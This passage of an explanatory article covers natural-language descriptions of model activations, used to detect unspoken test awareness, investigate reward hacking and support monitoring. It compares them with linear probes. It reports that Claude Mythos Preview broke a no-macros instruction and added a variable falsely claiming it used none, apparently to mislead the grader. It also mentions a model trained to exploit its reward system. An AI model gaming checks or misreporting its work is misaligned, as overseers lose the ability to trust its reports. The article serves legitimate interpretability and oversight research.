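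Nobody can check these results against what Claude believed, so the researchers tested them indirectly. They made the test prompts more realistic, which should make Claude less suspicious, and the measured awareness fell or stayed the same in all 11 evaluations. When they strengthened or weakened Claude's internal representation of being in a test, the measure also moved in the expected direction. This is good evidence that the descriptions reflect test awareness, but the percentages aren't reliable estimates of how often it occurs. In the blackmail test, the method found less awareness than Claude had expressed in writing, probably because the 50 randomly chosen tokens often missed the relevant passage.

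The study doesn't compare descriptions with asking Claude whether the conversation was a test. The researchers prefer descriptions because a question might lead Claude to notice clues it had missed, and because a deceptive model might not answer honestly. They acknowledge that a linear probe might detect the same awareness of being tested.

### Investigation and routine monitoring

The descriptions are most useful when an investigator doesn't yet know what to look for. During training, Claude Mythos Preview broke an instruction not to use macros, a kind of code shortcut, and added a variable to its script indicating that it had used none. A careful reader could have spotted the contradiction, but the descriptions added a likely motive, because they referred to misleading whoever would grade the task.

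Anthropic also gave the method to AI agents investigating a model deliberately trained to exploit flaws in its reward system. Agents with these descriptions could find the root cause without access to the model's training data. The researchers had not reliably seen this with earlier tools, and sparse autoencoders did not reliably help.

These descriptions are hard to use for routine monitoring because each takes about 500 output tokens. Describing every token of a 2,000-token reply would mean generating a million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that describing every token becomes impractical even for a single transcript once it exceeds about 10,000 tokens.

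The descriptions also often contain false details. A description of a text about Korean history, for example, may name a source that the text never mentions. Themes are more reliable than details, and claims that recur over several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. An investigator can check the claims in a description against other evidence more easily than an automatic alarm can.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether a monitor could use the descriptions to tell a true account of a conversation from similar false ones. The tests used publicly released autoencoders for two models with 7 and 12 billion parameters. The measure compares a monitor's score with its score when it gets the wrong evidence:

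gain = (score − score with shuffled evidence) / (perfect score − score with shuffled evidence)

A language model that read the descriptions had a gain of 12% for one model and about 25% for the other, compared with 92% to 100% when it read the conversation itself. The descriptions usually identified which conversation an activation came from but lost most of the details needed to judge a specific claim. Anthropic's larger versions may do better, but a good reconstruction score wouldn't prove that they do, because the model that rebuilds the activation may decode the words differently from how a human would read them.

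Denamganaï also tested whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer, which the conversation couldn't reveal. Running the model again without the hint gave the correct label. A linear probe detected the hint's effect from the activations of both models, but the written descriptions never mentioned the hint. When an operator already knows what to look for, a probe can therefore be more accurate than a written description and take less compute. An investigator could use descriptions to discover a pattern such as unspoken test awareness, confirm it by other means, and then train a probe to look for it in every conversation.
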